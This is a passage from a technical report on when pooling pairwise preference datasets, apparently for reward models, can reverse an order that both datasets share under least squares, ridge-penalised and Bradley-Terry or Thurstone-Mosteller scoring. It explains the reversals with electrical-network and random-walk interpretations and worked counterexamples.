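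The row geometric mean rules out reversals for the same reason as the row sum, since taking logarithms turns the product of a row into a sum. It also ignores comparisons among other alternatives when ordering two given ones, but this weakness does no harm with a complete matrix, because every alternative has been compared with the same others. When some pairs are missing, the usual extension is least squares on the logarithms, which can reverse an agreed order just as ordinary least squares can.

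## When does least squares keep the order of two responses?

When two datasets agree on the order of two responses, fitting the pooled data by least squares can reverse that order, but only for some pairs of datasets and some pairs of responses. Whether a reversal is possible depends only on the datasets' comparison structures, meaning which pairs of responses the annotators judge and how often, so you can check for it before collecting any judgments.

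### Pooled scores as an average

Write $q^{(1)}$ and $q^{(2)}$ for the least squares scores of datasets 1 and 2, and $q$ for the scores of the pool. The separate scores solve $L_1q^{(1)}=s_1$ and $L_2q^{(2)}=s_2$, and the pooled scores solve $(L_1+L_2)\,q=s_1+s_2$. Substituting for the row sums gives

$$(L_1+L_2)\,q=L_1q^{(1)}+L_2q^{(2)}.$$

This looks like a weighted average. The average $x$ of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, satisfies $(w_1+w_2)\,x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Here the Laplacians take the place of the weights, so $q$ is a *matrix-weighted average* of the two sets of scores.

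A response A can lead B in both datasets and lose that lead when least squares pools them. Pooling multiplies each dataset's vector of scores by a matrix, which mixes the entries, so the pooled gap between A and B can depend on where each dataset puts C. An ordinary average of the two gaps would preserve the lead, because the average of two positive numbers is positive.

The mixing disappears when the comparison structures are proportional. Suppose dataset 2 has $c$ times as many comparisons of every pair as dataset 1. Then $L_2=cL_1$, and the formula becomes $(1+c)L_1q=L_1(q^{(1)}+c\,q^{(2)})$. If the graph is connected, we can cancel $L_1$, because all the scores sum to zero:

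$$q=\frac{q^{(1)}+c\,q^{(2)}}{1+c}.$$

Every pooled gap is now an ordinary average of the two separate gaps, so no reversal is possible. Csató proves the case $c=1$, where the structures are identical, and this is why least squares is result consistent. The value of $c$ doesn't have to be a whole number. Csató points out that the matches matrix can hold any non-negative numbers, which helps sports forecasters who want recent matches to count for more. So if two campaigns used the same list of pairs, an analyst can count each comparison from the older one as half a comparison without risking a reversal.

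The formula extends to any number of datasets. It also extends to linear models that compute scores from features of the responses, where matrices built from those features replace the Laplacians.

### The pooled example, solved

Datasets 1 and 2 from the running example are far from proportional, since only the first compares B with C and only the second compares A with C. The pooled system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}70&-20&-50\\-20&70&-50\\-50&-50&100\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q_A\\q_B\\q_C\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}18\\36\\-54\end{pmatrix}.$$

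Because the scores sum to zero, the last row reduces to $150\,q_C=-54$, so $q_C=-0.36$. The first row then gives $70q_A=20q_B$. Together with $q_A+q_B=0.36$, this gives $q_A=0.08$ and $q_B=0.28$.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| C | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.36 |

A's pooled score is lower than its score in either dataset, and B's is higher than in either. No ordinary average could do that.

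The comparisons with C reverse the order of A and B. In dataset 1, B beat C by an average margin of 0.8. In dataset 2, A beat C by only 0.28. Scores that matched both margins would put B 0.52 above A, but A leads by 0.2 in the direct comparisons. No three scores can fit all three margins, so least squares spreads the error across them. It puts B 0.64 above C instead of 0.8, A 0.44 above C instead of 0.28, and A 0.2 below B instead of 0.2 above.

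Each of these misfits equals 8 net wins (50 × 0.16 for each pair with C, and 20 × 0.4 for A and B). B did 8 net wins better against C than the scores predict, and 8 worse against A. A did 8 worse than predicted against C, and 8 better against B. These differences cancel for every response, which is all that the least squares equations require.

### Comparisons as wires

The result is easier to understand if we treat the comparison graph as an electrical network, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) do in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Each compared pair is a wire, and the number of comparisons is its *conductance*, the reciprocal of its resistance. A pair compared fifty times has five times the conductance of a pair compared ten times.

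The picture works because uncertain estimates combine in the same way as resistors, with variance as the resistance. If one estimate links A to C and another links C to B, their variances add, like resistors in series. Two independent estimates of the same gap combine like resistors in parallel, and the more precise one gets more weight. *Network meta-analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2021) uses this analogy for medical trials. Network meta-analysis pools trials of different treatments to compare all of them, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. In the paper's main example, 26 trials cover 11 treatments for depression, but only 20 of the 55 possible pairs have been compared directly.

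The pooled data contain two routes between A and B:

- The direct route has a conductance of 20, and A is ahead by 0.2.
- On the route through C, B is ahead by 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52. Two wires of conductance 50 in series have a combined conductance of 1/(1/50 + 1/50) = 25.

B's pooled lead is the average over the two routes, weighted by conductance:

$$q_B-q_A=\frac{20\times(-0.2)+25\times0.52}{20+25}=0.2.$$

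Dataset 1 compares B with C, and dataset 2 compares C with A. Pooling them creates an indirect comparison of A with B, through C, that neither group of annotators made. Least squares gives this indirect comparison more weight than the 20 direct comparisons.

The indirect comparison is useful only if both groups judged C in the same way. Davies and colleagues list consistency between direct and indirect evidence among the assumptions of network meta-analysis. That assumption fails here, since the direct evidence favours A by 0.2 and the indirect evidence favours B by 0.52.

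B could overtake A in the pool even with a narrower win over C than 45 to 5. At 36 to 14, B's indirect lead would be 0.16, and A and B would tie because 25 × 0.16 = 20 × 0.2. At 37 to 13, B would be ahead. In dataset 1 alone, A stays 0.2 above B in all these cases, because A's only link to the other two responses is the direct comparison with B.

Pooling improves the comparison network because it lowers the *effective resistance* between A and B from 1/10 in each dataset to 1/45 in the pool. The effective resistance between two responses is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between them, and extra comparisons can never raise it. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) concludes that the square root of this resistance is the key property of a comparison graph for how quickly errors shrink. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the error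 of a Bradley-Terry gap, and the pair-specific term in that bound also depends on the resistance. But they assume that one set of true scores lies behind every comparison. If the two groups want different things, a lower resistance just means that the pooled gap is a more precise estimate of a compromise.

### A tie that doesn't survive

The A, B, C example relies on strong disagreement about C and a missing pair in each dataset. Csató gives a subtler example with four responses, the one mentioned above with a pooled gap of 1/17.

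| Pair | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | no comparisons | 1–0 |
| 1 against 3 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 1 against 4 | 1–1 | 0–1 |
| 2 against 3 | 1–1 | 0–1 |
| 2 against 4 | 0–1 | 1–0 |

Responses 1 and 2 tie at −1/6 in the first dataset and at −1/4 in the second, but pooling the datasets puts response 2 ahead. This happens even though both responses have a row sum of −1 in each dataset.

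In the first dataset, response 1 was compared with response 4 twice and response 3 once, while response 2 was compared with 3 twice and 4 once. This imbalance made no difference to how 1 and 2 ranked, because 3 and 4 both scored 1/6. In the second dataset, 3 scored a full point higher than 4 (3/4 against −1/4), but that made no difference either, because 1 and 2 were each compared with both of them once. Pooling combines the imbalance from the first dataset with the score difference from the second. Response 2 now gets credit for having been compared more often with the stronger response, 3, even though 3 was no stronger than 4 in the dataset those comparisons came from.

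As in the earlier four-response example, more comparisons and a slight shift toward response 1 would turn the broken tie into a reversal.

### An exact condition

Both examples depend on a third response that connects comparisons from the two datasets and whose estimated quality differs between them. Starting from the averaging formula, a few lines of algebra turn this into an exact test for any pair of responses $i$ and $j$. The test isn't one of Csató's theorems, and it assumes that both comparison graphs are connected.

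Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 for response $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $v$ solve

$$(L_1+L_2)\,v=e_i-e_j.$$

Han and colleagues explain what $v$ means physically. If one unit of current enters the pooled network at $i$ and leaves it at $j$, then $v_k$ is the voltage at response $k$. Multiplying the averaging formula by $v$ gives the pooled gap:

$$q_i-q_j=(L_1v)\cdot q^{(1)}+(L_2v)\cdot q^{(2)}.$$

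Each entry of $L_1v$ is the net current that leaves the corresponding response through dataset 1's wires. Let $\alpha$ be the entry for $i$, which is the share of the current from $i$ that leaves through those wires. It lies between 0 and 1 because $i$ has the highest voltage, so no current flows back into it. For a third response $k$, call the entry $t_k$. No current enters or leaves the network at $k$, so $t_k$ is the net current that arrives through dataset 2's wires and leaves through dataset 1's.

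The entries of $L_1v$ sum to zero, as do those of $L_2v$, so we can measure all scores relative to $j$. The pooled gap then becomes

$$q_i-q_j=\alpha\,g_1+(1-\alpha)\,g_2+\sum_{k\neq i,j}t_k\,\delta_k,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the leads of $i$ over $j$ in the two datasets, and

$$\delta_k=\left(q^{(1)}_k-q^{(1)}_j\right)-\left(q^{(2)}_k-q^{(2)}_j\right)$$

is how much higher dataset 1 places $k$, relative to $j$, than dataset 2 does.

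Only the sum can cause a reversal, because the first two terms are an ordinary average of the two leads. In the running example, 4/9 of the current flows straight from A to B. The other 5/9 flows from A to C through dataset 2 and from C to B through dataset 1, so $t_C=5/9$. These fractions are also the weights of the two routes, 20/45 and 25/45. C is 0.8 below B in dataset 1 and 0.08 below B in dataset 2, so $\delta_C=-0.72$. A's pooled lead is therefore 0.2 − 5/9 × 0.72 = −0.2.

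Least squares keeps the order of $i$ and $j$, whatever the annotators decide, exactly when no current passes from one dataset to the other at any third response. Equivalently, $L_1v$ is a positive multiple of $e_i-e_j$.

For one direction, if every $t_k$ is zero, the pooled gap is $\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2$. Both weights are positive. If $\alpha$ were zero, dataset 1's wires would carry no current. Since its graph is connected, every response would then have the same voltage, including $i$ and $j$, which is impossible. The same argument for dataset 2 shows that $1-\alpha$ can't be zero.

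Conversely, if $t_k$ isn't zero for some $k$, the design fails the test and allows outright reversals as well as broken ties. In a connected graph, any set of scores can arise if the differences aren't too large for the margins to match. The scores result when the average margin of each compared pair equals its score difference. Whole wins and losses can only approximate these margins, but with enough comparisons per pair they come close enough. Suppose $i$ has a tiny lead over $j$ in both datasets. In dataset 1, $k$ is well above $j$ if $t_k$ is negative and well below $j$ if it is positive, and all other third responses are level with $j$. In dataset 2, every third response is level with $j$. The sum is then negative and outweighs the tiny leads, so $j$ comes out ahead after pooling.

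In network meta-analysis, Davies and colleagues use the term *evidence flow* for what this report calls current. They note that at every treatment between the two being compared, as much evidence flows out as flows in. This is always true of the network as a whole, but pooling is safe only if it is also true of each dataset separately.

The voltages can also be read as probabilities. Suppose a walker moves around the pooled graph, stepping from each response to a neighbour with probability proportional to the number of comparisons between the two. If the voltage is 1 at $i$ and 0 at $j$, then the voltage at $k$ is the probability that a walker who starts from $k$ reaches $i$ before $j$. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) credits Kakutani with first noticing the connection, in 1945. *Random Walks and Electric Networks* explains why it holds. At every response other than $i$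 and $j$, the voltage and the probability are both the weighted average of their values at the neighbours, and they have the same values at $i$ and $j$, so they agree everywhere.

Least squares keeps the order of $i$ and $j$ if, from every response other than $i$ and $j$, the walker's chance of reaching $i$ before $j$ is the same whether the first step follows dataset 1's comparisons or dataset 2's. In the running example, a first step from C always leads to B in dataset 1 and to A in dataset 2, so the chance of reaching A before B is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The condition fails by the largest possible difference.

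### Designs that pass

Proportional structures pass for every pair, because the walker's first step has the same probabilities in both datasets.

A pair also passes if, within each dataset, $i$ and $j$ have each been compared equally often with every third response. In that case the walker is always as likely to step onto $i$ as onto $j$, so the chance of reaching $i$ first is one half from everywhere else. In the algebra, the two columns of $L_1$ for $i$ and $j$ cancel except in the rows for $i$ and $j$ themselves:

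$$L_1(e_i-e_j)=(d_i+m_{ij})(e_i-e_j),$$

with the counts taken from dataset 1. The same goes for dataset 2, so $v$ is a multiple of $e_i-e_j$ and no current passes through any third response. The gap between $i$ and $j$ is then simply $(s_i-s_j)/(d_i+m_{ij})$, which is why least squares ranks such pairs by their row sums, as the previous section noted.

Chebotarev and Shamis, in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, call a group of responses a *macrovertex* if its members have all been compared equally often with each response outside the group. The condition here is that $i$ and $j$ form a macrovertex in both datasets, which can otherwise differ a lot. Suppose one campaign compares each of ten new responses 20 times with reference response R and 5 times with reference response S, and a second campaign compares each of them 5 times with R and 40 times with S. The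 comparison counts in the two campaigns aren't proportional, and the campaigns may disagree completely about R and S. Even so, pooling can't reverse the order of any two new responses.

Equal opposition in the pool is not enough for least squares to keep the order of two responses. In the running example, A and B have each been compared with C 50 times, so they form a perfect macrovertex in the pool, and least squares ranks them by their row sums of 18 and 36. But one group of annotators made all of A's comparisons with C, and the other group made all of B's. Someone who saw only the merged counts would think the design was excellent for comparing A with B.

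Only links that carry current between two responses affect their order. If a third response is connected to the rest of the pooled graph by a single link, no current between the other two flows through it, so differences between the datasets on that link don't affect their order. If direct comparisons are the only route between $i$ and $j$ in the pool, pooling also keeps their order. If the only route runs through one third response, each dataset must supply the same share of the comparisons on both links. The Simpson's paradox example with responses D, E and F breaks this rule by a wide margin. The first group made 10 of the 110 comparisons between D and F, but 100 of the 110 between E and F. Had it made 5 of 55 comparisons between E and F, each group would have had the same weight on both links, and pooling would have kept the preference between D and E that both groups shared.

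Preference datasets that weren't designed for pooling will rarely pass the test exactly. Failing it means that some results would produce a reversal, not that one has happened. Under the formula for the pooled gap, the order reverses only if the crossing currents multiplied by the disagreements outweigh the average of the two leads. With a single third response, the crossing current can't exceed 1, so the order can reverse only if the datasets disagree about that response by more than the smaller of the two leads. Pairs with small leads are therefore much more vulnerable to reversal than pairs with large ones.

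### What a ridge penalty changes

Analysts can add a ridge penalty to least squares as well as to Bradley-Terry. They then minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\left(\frac{a_{ij}}{m_{ij}}-(q_i-q_j)\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i q_i^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger pull toward zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $(L+\lambda I)\,q=s$. This is generalised row sum in different clothes. If $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$, the generalised row sums are these scores multiplied by $\lambda+mn$, so the rankings are identical. A weak penalty gives nearly the least squares ranking and a strong one nearly the row sum ranking.

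Chebotarev and Shamis prove a closely related result in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*. If we fit least squares with the sum of squared scores held fixed, the solution is proportional to the generalised row sums for some $\varepsilon$. In *Preference fusion*, they also call the method a "Bayesian modification" of least squares, since the penalty acts like a prior belief that the scores are close to zero.

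There are two good reasons to use a penalty. It gives a single answer for any data, as it does with Bradley-Terry, and a large enough penalty prevents a defect of plain least squares that Chebotarev and Shamis point out, in which a win can lower a response's score. Suppose response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 4, each by the maximum margin of 1. The fitted scores of responses 1 and 4 then differ by more than the maximum margin, so adding a win for response 1 over response 4 lowers response 1's score. Chebotarev and Shamis call a value of $\varepsilon$ *reasonable* if a clear win can never count against a response and a clear loss can never count in its favour. That requires $\varepsilon\le1/(m(n-2))$, or in terms of the penalty, $\lambda\ge m(n-2)$.

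But a penalty can cost least squares its one firm guarantee. If both datasets and the pool use the same $\lambda$, the averaging formula becomes

$$(L_1+L_2+\lambda I)\,q=(L_1+\lambda I)\,q^{(1)}+(L_2+\lambda I)\,q^{(2)}.$$

The weights on the right add up to $L_1+L_2+2\lambda I$, which isn't the matrix on the left, so the pooled scores are no longer an average of the separate ones, even if the two datasets have the same structure.

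Csató shows that duplicating a dataset can break a tie when $\varepsilon$ is held fixed. In his example, response 1 has a win and a draw against response 2 and a draw against response 3, and response 2 has three wins over response 3. With $\varepsilon=1/3$, which means $\lambda=3$, the generalised row sums are 2, 2 and −4, so responses 1 and 2 tie. With two copies of the same data, the sums are 4.54, 3.94 and −8.48, so response 1 is ahead.

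Fitting two copies of a dataset with penalty $\lambda$ is the same as fitting one copy with penalty $\lambda/2$. Pooling therefore weakens the effect of the penalty and moves the ranking away from row sums and toward least squares. Responses 1 and 2 have row sums of 1 and 2, which favour response 2, but least squares scores of 10/33 and 7/33, which favour response 1. The order changes at exactly $\lambda=3$, which is why Csató's example has a tie that pooling breaks. With a slightly stronger penalty, pooling reverses the order instead. At $\lambda=4$, response 2 leads by 15/97 to 14/97 in each of the two identical datasets, but response 1 leads by 12/61 to 11/61 in the pool.

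Letting the penalty grow with the data fixes this. If the datasets have the same structure and the pool uses $2\lambda$, both sides of the formula have the same total weight, and the pooled scores are again the plain average of $q^{(1)}$ and $q^{(2)}$. More generally, if dataset 2 has $c$ times as many comparisons of every pair, its penalty should be $c\lambda$ and the pool's $(1+c)\lambda$. Csató (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative properties of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, argues for this on the grounds of *homogeneity*, which requires that multiplying all the results and all the counts by the same number leave the ranking unchanged. A fixed $\varepsilon$ violates homogeneity, but an $\varepsilon$ inversely proportional to the amount of data satisfies it. Setting $\varepsilon$ at the upper end of the reasonable range makes it shrink this way automatically, because the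 largest pair count $m$ grows with the data.

In code, which version a program uses can depend on whether it sums or averages the squared errors. A fixed penalty violates homogeneity when added to the sum but satisfies it when added to the average, because the latter is equivalent to adding a penalty to the sum that grows with the number of comparisons.

There is still a case for the fixed penalty if it represents a prior belief, because a Bayesian would count that belief only once, however much evidence arrives. Two independent datasets with identical results are stronger evidence than one, so they should override the prior more fully. If the penalty grows with the data, its influence never fades, so the scores stay compressed toward zero and the ranking stays partway to the row-sum ranking. This argument is weaker if the second dataset is a copy of the first, since it then contains no new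 evidence. If the main concern is that pooling shouldn't upset agreed orders, I think the growing penalty is the better choice, though it adjusts less for opponents' strength.

Neither version guarantees that pooling keeps the order when datasets have different structures. In the running example, B leads A in the pool by $18/(90+\lambda)$, so no penalty puts A ahead. A penalty can change the order within dataset 1, where B has a much larger row sum. When $\lambda$ is below 25/3, or about 8.3, A leads in both datasets and pooling reverses the order. Above that value, B leads in dataset 1 while A still leads in dataset 2, so the datasets no longer agree. The smallest reasonable penalty for dataset 1 is 50, which prevents the reversal only by wrongly ranking B first there, as ranking by row sums does.

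## Does Bradley-Terry keep the order of two responses?

Reward models use Bradley-Terry, not least squares, so the safe designs from the previous section help them only if they are also safe under Bradley-Terry. Pooling can't reverse the order of two responses under either method if, within each dataset, both were compared equally often with any given third response. Using the same comparison structure in every dataset is safe under least squares, but not under Bradley-Terry when there are four or more responses.

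### When the order follows the wins

As the first section showed, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores make each response's expected wins equal its total wins $w_i$:

$$w_i=\sum_k m_{ik}\,\sigma(u_i-u_k).$$

The outcomes appear only on the left, as win totals. If two datasets compare the same pairs the same number of times and have the same win totals, they have the same fitted scores, no matter which response beat which. The win totals are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that they contain all the information in the data about the scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits Joe (1988) with relating the model to its sufficient statistic.

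Suppose now that $i$ and $j$ have each met every third response equally often. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w_i-w_j=m_{ij}\left[\sigma(u_i-u_j)-\sigma(u_j-u_i)\right]+\sum_{k\neq i,j}m_{ik}\left[\sigma(u_i-u_k)-\sigma(u_j-u_k)\right].$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, every bracket is positive if $u_i$ is larger than $u_j$, negative if it is smaller, and zero if they are equal. The response with more wins therefore has the higher score. In a balanced design this applies to every pair, so Bradley-Terry ranks all responses by their wins. González-Díaz and colleagues note that Zermelo established this in 1929.

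Wins add when datasets are combined. If $i$ and $j$ have faced equal opposition within each dataset, then a response with more wins in both datasets has more wins in the pool, and Bradley-Terry still ranks it higher. For this reason, pooling the two campaigns that compare ten new responses with references R and S doesn't reverse the order of any two new responses that both campaigns rank the same way, even though the campaigns' structures aren't proportional.

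### The A, B, C example under Bradley-Terry

In the running example, A leads B by 0.405 in each dataset. In the pool, A and B are compared with each other 20 times and with C 50 times each, so the one with more wins ranks higher. A has 44 wins (12 over B and 32 over C), and B has 53 (8 over A and 45 over C). B therefore ranks first, and solving the equations gives it a lead of about 0.48.

| Pair | Actual result | Result expected from the pooled scores |
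|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12–8 | 7.6–12.4 |
| A against C | 32–18 | 36.4–13.6 |
| B against C | 45–5 | 40.6–9.4 |

The fitted scores give B a 62 per cent chance of beating A, although A won 60 per cent of their direct comparisons, both in the pool and in each dataset. For each pair, the predicted number of wins differs from the actual number by about 4.4. A won more often than predicted against B and less often against C, and these errors cancel in every response's total.

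In the pooled data, most annotators preferred A to B, A to C and B to C, so the majorities together give the ranking A, B, C. A method that reproduces such a ranking has what Noothigattu and colleagues call *pairwise majority consistency*, and they prove that Bradley-Terry and many related models lack it. In their smallest example, $a$ beats $b$ 3–2, $a$ beats $c$ 3–2, and $b$ beats $c$ 10–1. Bradley-Terry scores $b$ 0.316 higher than $a$, because $b$'s 10–1 win over $c$ outweighs $a$'s one-vote majority over $b$.

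They also sampled sets of three responses uniformly over the possible win rates. Among the sets whose majorities form a consistent ranking, Bradley-Terry departed from that ranking in 16.6 per cent of cases. If all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins, and the exact share, calculated as a volume, is one sixth. So a balanced design, although it rules out reversals from pooling, can still produce a ranking that contradicts the majority on some pair.

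### A counterexample and a theorem

Noothigattu and colleagues' own example of a reversal is starker than the running one. With the responses renamed P, Q and R, the counts are:

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 6–4 | 6–4 | 12–8 |
| Q against R | 100–1 | no comparisons | 100–1 |
| R against P | no comparisons | 100–1 | 100–1 |

Each dataset is a chain, so Bradley-Terry reproduces its win rates exactly, and P leads Q by 0.405 in both. Pooling the datasets reverses this small lead and makes it much larger, with Q ahead of P by about 3.9 and R halfway between them.

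The same reversal happens under the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve: P leads by 0.253 in each dataset and trails by 1.973 in the pool. Both models are *random utility models*, in which the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $F(u_i-u_j)$ for some rising curve $F$. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood violates separability for every such model whose curve is strictly increasing, differentiable and *strictly log-concave*. Strict log-concavity means that the logarithm of $F$ bends downward everywhere, so the likelihood has at most one peak when the comparison graph is connected.

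Their proof adjusts the example so that the preference for P over Q is as weak as one likes.

1. Let P beat Q by $5+\varepsilon$ to $5-\varepsilon$ in each dataset, and keep the two 100–1 results. Fractions do no harm, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves the fit unchanged. For any positive $\varepsilon$, P leads Q in both datasets.
2. At $\varepsilon=0$, P and Q are level at 20 comparisons in the pool, 10–10. Reversing every result and swapping the labels P and Q gives back the same pool. The fitted scores must have the same symmetry, which puts R exactly halfway between P and Q.
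3. If Q were level with P or below it, moving Q up and P down by equal amounts would raise the likelihood, because it would fit the two 100–1 results better. So Q is strictly above P.
4. The fitted scores change continuously with $\varepsilon$. For a small enough positive $\varepsilon$, Q is still above P in the pool, while P is above Q in each dataset.

The result didn't surprise them. They call separability "an extremely strong requirement" and cite Myerson's work to show that it restricts a method to linear rules. Maximum likelihood isn't linear. They call its behaviour in the example "perfectly sensible". In each dataset alone, the model can fit the weak preference for P over Q without fitting anything else worse. The pooled data contain a strong consensus for Q over R over P, so ranking P above Q to match a 12–8 result would make the fit much worse.

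That defence works if the 222 comparisons come from one crowd and the model should describe its overall tendencies. It works less well if the datasets were pooled because they measure the same thing. The first group never compared P with R, but its scores put P so far above R that P should win more than 99 per cent of comparisons between them. The second group, which never compared Q with R, preferred R to P 100 times out of 101. No single set of scores could plausibly have produced both datasets, and neither group held the "consensus" that the pooled ranking follows.

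### Why Thurstone-Mosteller can fail where Bradley-Terry can't

Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how often separability fails. They sampled pairs of datasets, each with three responses and the same number of comparisons for every pair of responses, and fitted the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Separability failed for about 1.5 per cent of the dataset pairs. This share grows with the number of responses, because there are more pairs of responses whose order can change.

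This figure doesn't apply to Bradley-Terry, whose failure rate in the same simulation would be zero. All the sampled datasets are balanced, and Bradley-Terry ranks responses in balanced data by their number of wins. Pooling adds those wins together, so a response with more wins in every dataset also has more in the pooled data. The figure is also a weak guide to ordinary preference data, which are rarely balanced and whose win rates aren't spread uniformly.

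The difference between the two models comes from their likelihood equations. For any curve $F$, the equation for response $i$ is

$$\sum_k h(u_i-u_k)\left[w_{ik}-m_{ik}F(u_i-u_k)\right]=0,\qquad h(x)=\frac{F'(x)}{F(x)\,(1-F(x))}.$$

The bracket is the number of wins above expectation against opponent $k$, and $h$ is the weight on each of those wins. For the logistic curve, $F'=F(1-F)$, so $h$ is always 1 and the equation reduces to setting actual wins equal to expected wins. For the normal curve, $h$ grows with the gap. It is about 1.60 for two equal responses and about 1.75 when one wins 80 per cent of the time, so a surplus win counts for more in a lopsided pairing than in an even one.

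A small example shows how this can reverse an order. (It follows from the equation above and isn't one of Noothigattu and colleagues' cases.) Each dataset contains 200 comparisons of every pair:

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 121–79 | 121–79 | 242–158 |
| 1 against 3 | 140–60 | 20–180 | 160–240 |
| 2 against 3 | 180–20 | 60–140 | 240–160 |
| Total wins of 1 and 2 | 261 and 259 | 141 and 139 | 402 and 398 |

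Response 1 has more wins than response 2 in each dataset and in the pool, so Bradley-Terry ranks response 1 higher in every case. Thurstone-Mosteller narrowly ranks response 2 higher in each dataset and response 1 higher in the pool.

To see why, suppose responses 1 and 2 had equal scores. The sign of the total in the equation then determines which should score higher. In the first dataset, response 1 has 21 more wins than expected against response 2, which contribute 33.5 at a weight of 1.60 each. Responses 1 and 2 together won 80 per cent of their comparisons with response 3, so response 1 should have won 160 and is 20 short. At a weight of 1.75 each, the missing wins contribute −35.0. The total is negative, so response 1 belongs below response 2. The second dataset gives the same numbers, this time because response 3 is much stronger than the other two.

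These opposite views of response 3 cancel out in the pool, leaving it level with the others. All the weights are then 1.60, so response 1's surplus of 42 wins against response 2 outweighs its shortfall of 40 against response 3, and response 1 comes out ahead.

### What maximum likelihood does guarantee

Violating separability is compatible with other good behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues prove two positive results, both of which cover Bradley-Terry.

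The first is *Pareto efficiency*. Suppose $a$ beat $b$ more often than $b$ beat $a$, and $a$ also beat every other response more often, and lost to it less often, than $b$ did. Then the fit ranks $a$ at least as high as $b$. If it ranked $b$ higher, swapping the two scores would raise the likelihood.

The conditions compare counts, and pooling adds the counts from each dataset. So if $a$ dominates $b$ in this way in both datasets, it also dominates $b$ in the pool, whatever the comparison structures, and pooling can't put $b$ ahead. But the conditions are hard to meet when the design is uneven. In dataset 1 of the running example, A has no wins over C because nobody compared them, so A doesn't dominate B.

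Noothigattu and colleagues motivate their definition with a crowd in which every member has a higher score for $a$ than for $b$. They argue that, with enough comparisons, each member's counts will very probably show the dominance. This argument works only if $a$ and $b$ are compared with each third response about equally often. Otherwise a stronger response with few comparisons can have fewer wins than a weaker response with many, as happens with A and C in dataset 1. The unequal counts in the P, Q, R example have the same effect, so the example does not contradict the theorem.

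The second result is *monotonicity*. Adding comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$ can't lower the score of $a$ relative to any other response, or raise the score of $b$ relative to any other. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this as their main theorem. It was already known for Bradley-Terry, where the likelihood equations make it easier to check, but the general proof has to track the scores of all the responses at once. Plain least squares doesn't guarantee monotonicity (see the previous section).

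Monotonicity doesn't prevent reversals, because a second dataset adds losses as well as wins. In dataset 1, C is so far below A that A should win about 93 per cent of their comparisons, or between 46 and 47 out of 50. In dataset 2, A wins only 32 and loses 18. Each win helps A and each loss hurts it, as monotonicity requires, but the losses have the larger total effect.

González-Díaz and colleagues first judged Bradley-Terry favourably in a 2011 working paper, which singled out two methods, maximum likelihood and *recursive Buchholz*, as behaving very well. Recursive Buchholz rates each player by its average result plus the average rating of its opponents. Multiplying that definition by the player's number of matches gives the least squares equation, so recursive Buchholz and least squares produce the same ranking. In the 2014 published version, generalised row sum also does well.

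Csató reports that most of the methods tested violate order preservation, but he doesn't say whether maximum likelihood is one of them. His impossibility theorem suggests that Bradley-Terry violates order preservation too, because it is self-consistent.

The example in Csató's proof doesn't quite show this, because response 3 never loses to its only opponents, responses 1 and 2, in the second dataset, so Bradley-Terry has no finite fit there. The fit becomes finite if every comparison is still repeated twenty times but response 3 beats responses 1 and 2 by 15–5 instead of 20–0. Bradley-Terry then ties responses 1 and 2 in both datasets but puts response 2 ahead by about 0.08 in the pool.

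Responses 1 and 2 each have 35 wins from 80 comparisons in that pool. As under least squares, response 2 gains from being compared more often with the strong response 3. With enough comparisons, a slight shift toward response 1 turns the broken tie into a reversal, so Bradley-Terry also fails order preservation.

### The same list of pairs isn't enough

In all the Bradley-Terry reversals so far, the datasets have different comparison structures. But Bradley-Terry can also reverse an order shared by all the datasets when their structures are identical, as the following derivation from the likelihood equations shows.

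Four responses form a chain, W to X to Y to Z. Both groups of annotators compare each adjacent pair ten times and compare no other pairs.

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| W against X | 9–1 | 3–7 | 12–8 |
| X against Y | 3–7 | 9–1 | 12–8 |
| Y against Z | 3–7 | 3–7 | 6–14 |
| W's lead over Z, Bradley-Terry | 0.503 | 0.503 | −0.036 |
| W's lead over Z, least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

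In a chain, Bradley-Terry fits the win rate on every link exactly. For the middle link, between X and Y, adding the equations for W and X cancels their comparisons with each other and leaves X's actual wins over Y equal to its expected wins over Y. The score gap across each link is therefore the logarithm of the odds on that link, and W's lead over Z is the sum of the three gaps.

In the first dataset that sum is $\ln(9/1)+\ln(3/7)+\ln(3/7)=2.197-0.847-0.847=0.503$. The second dataset has the same three terms in a different order. In the pool, the sum is $\ln(12/8)+\ln(12/8)+\ln(6/14)=0.405+0.405-0.847$, which is just below zero. Each dataset's scores give W a 62 per cent chance of beating Z, and the pooled scores give it 49 per cent. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons with the same win rates would change none of these numbers.

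In both datasets, Y is 1.350 below W and Z is 0.503 below W. The two groups differ only on X, which is 2.197 below W for the first group and 0.847 above W for the second. That difference is enough to put Z ahead of W when the datasets are pooled.

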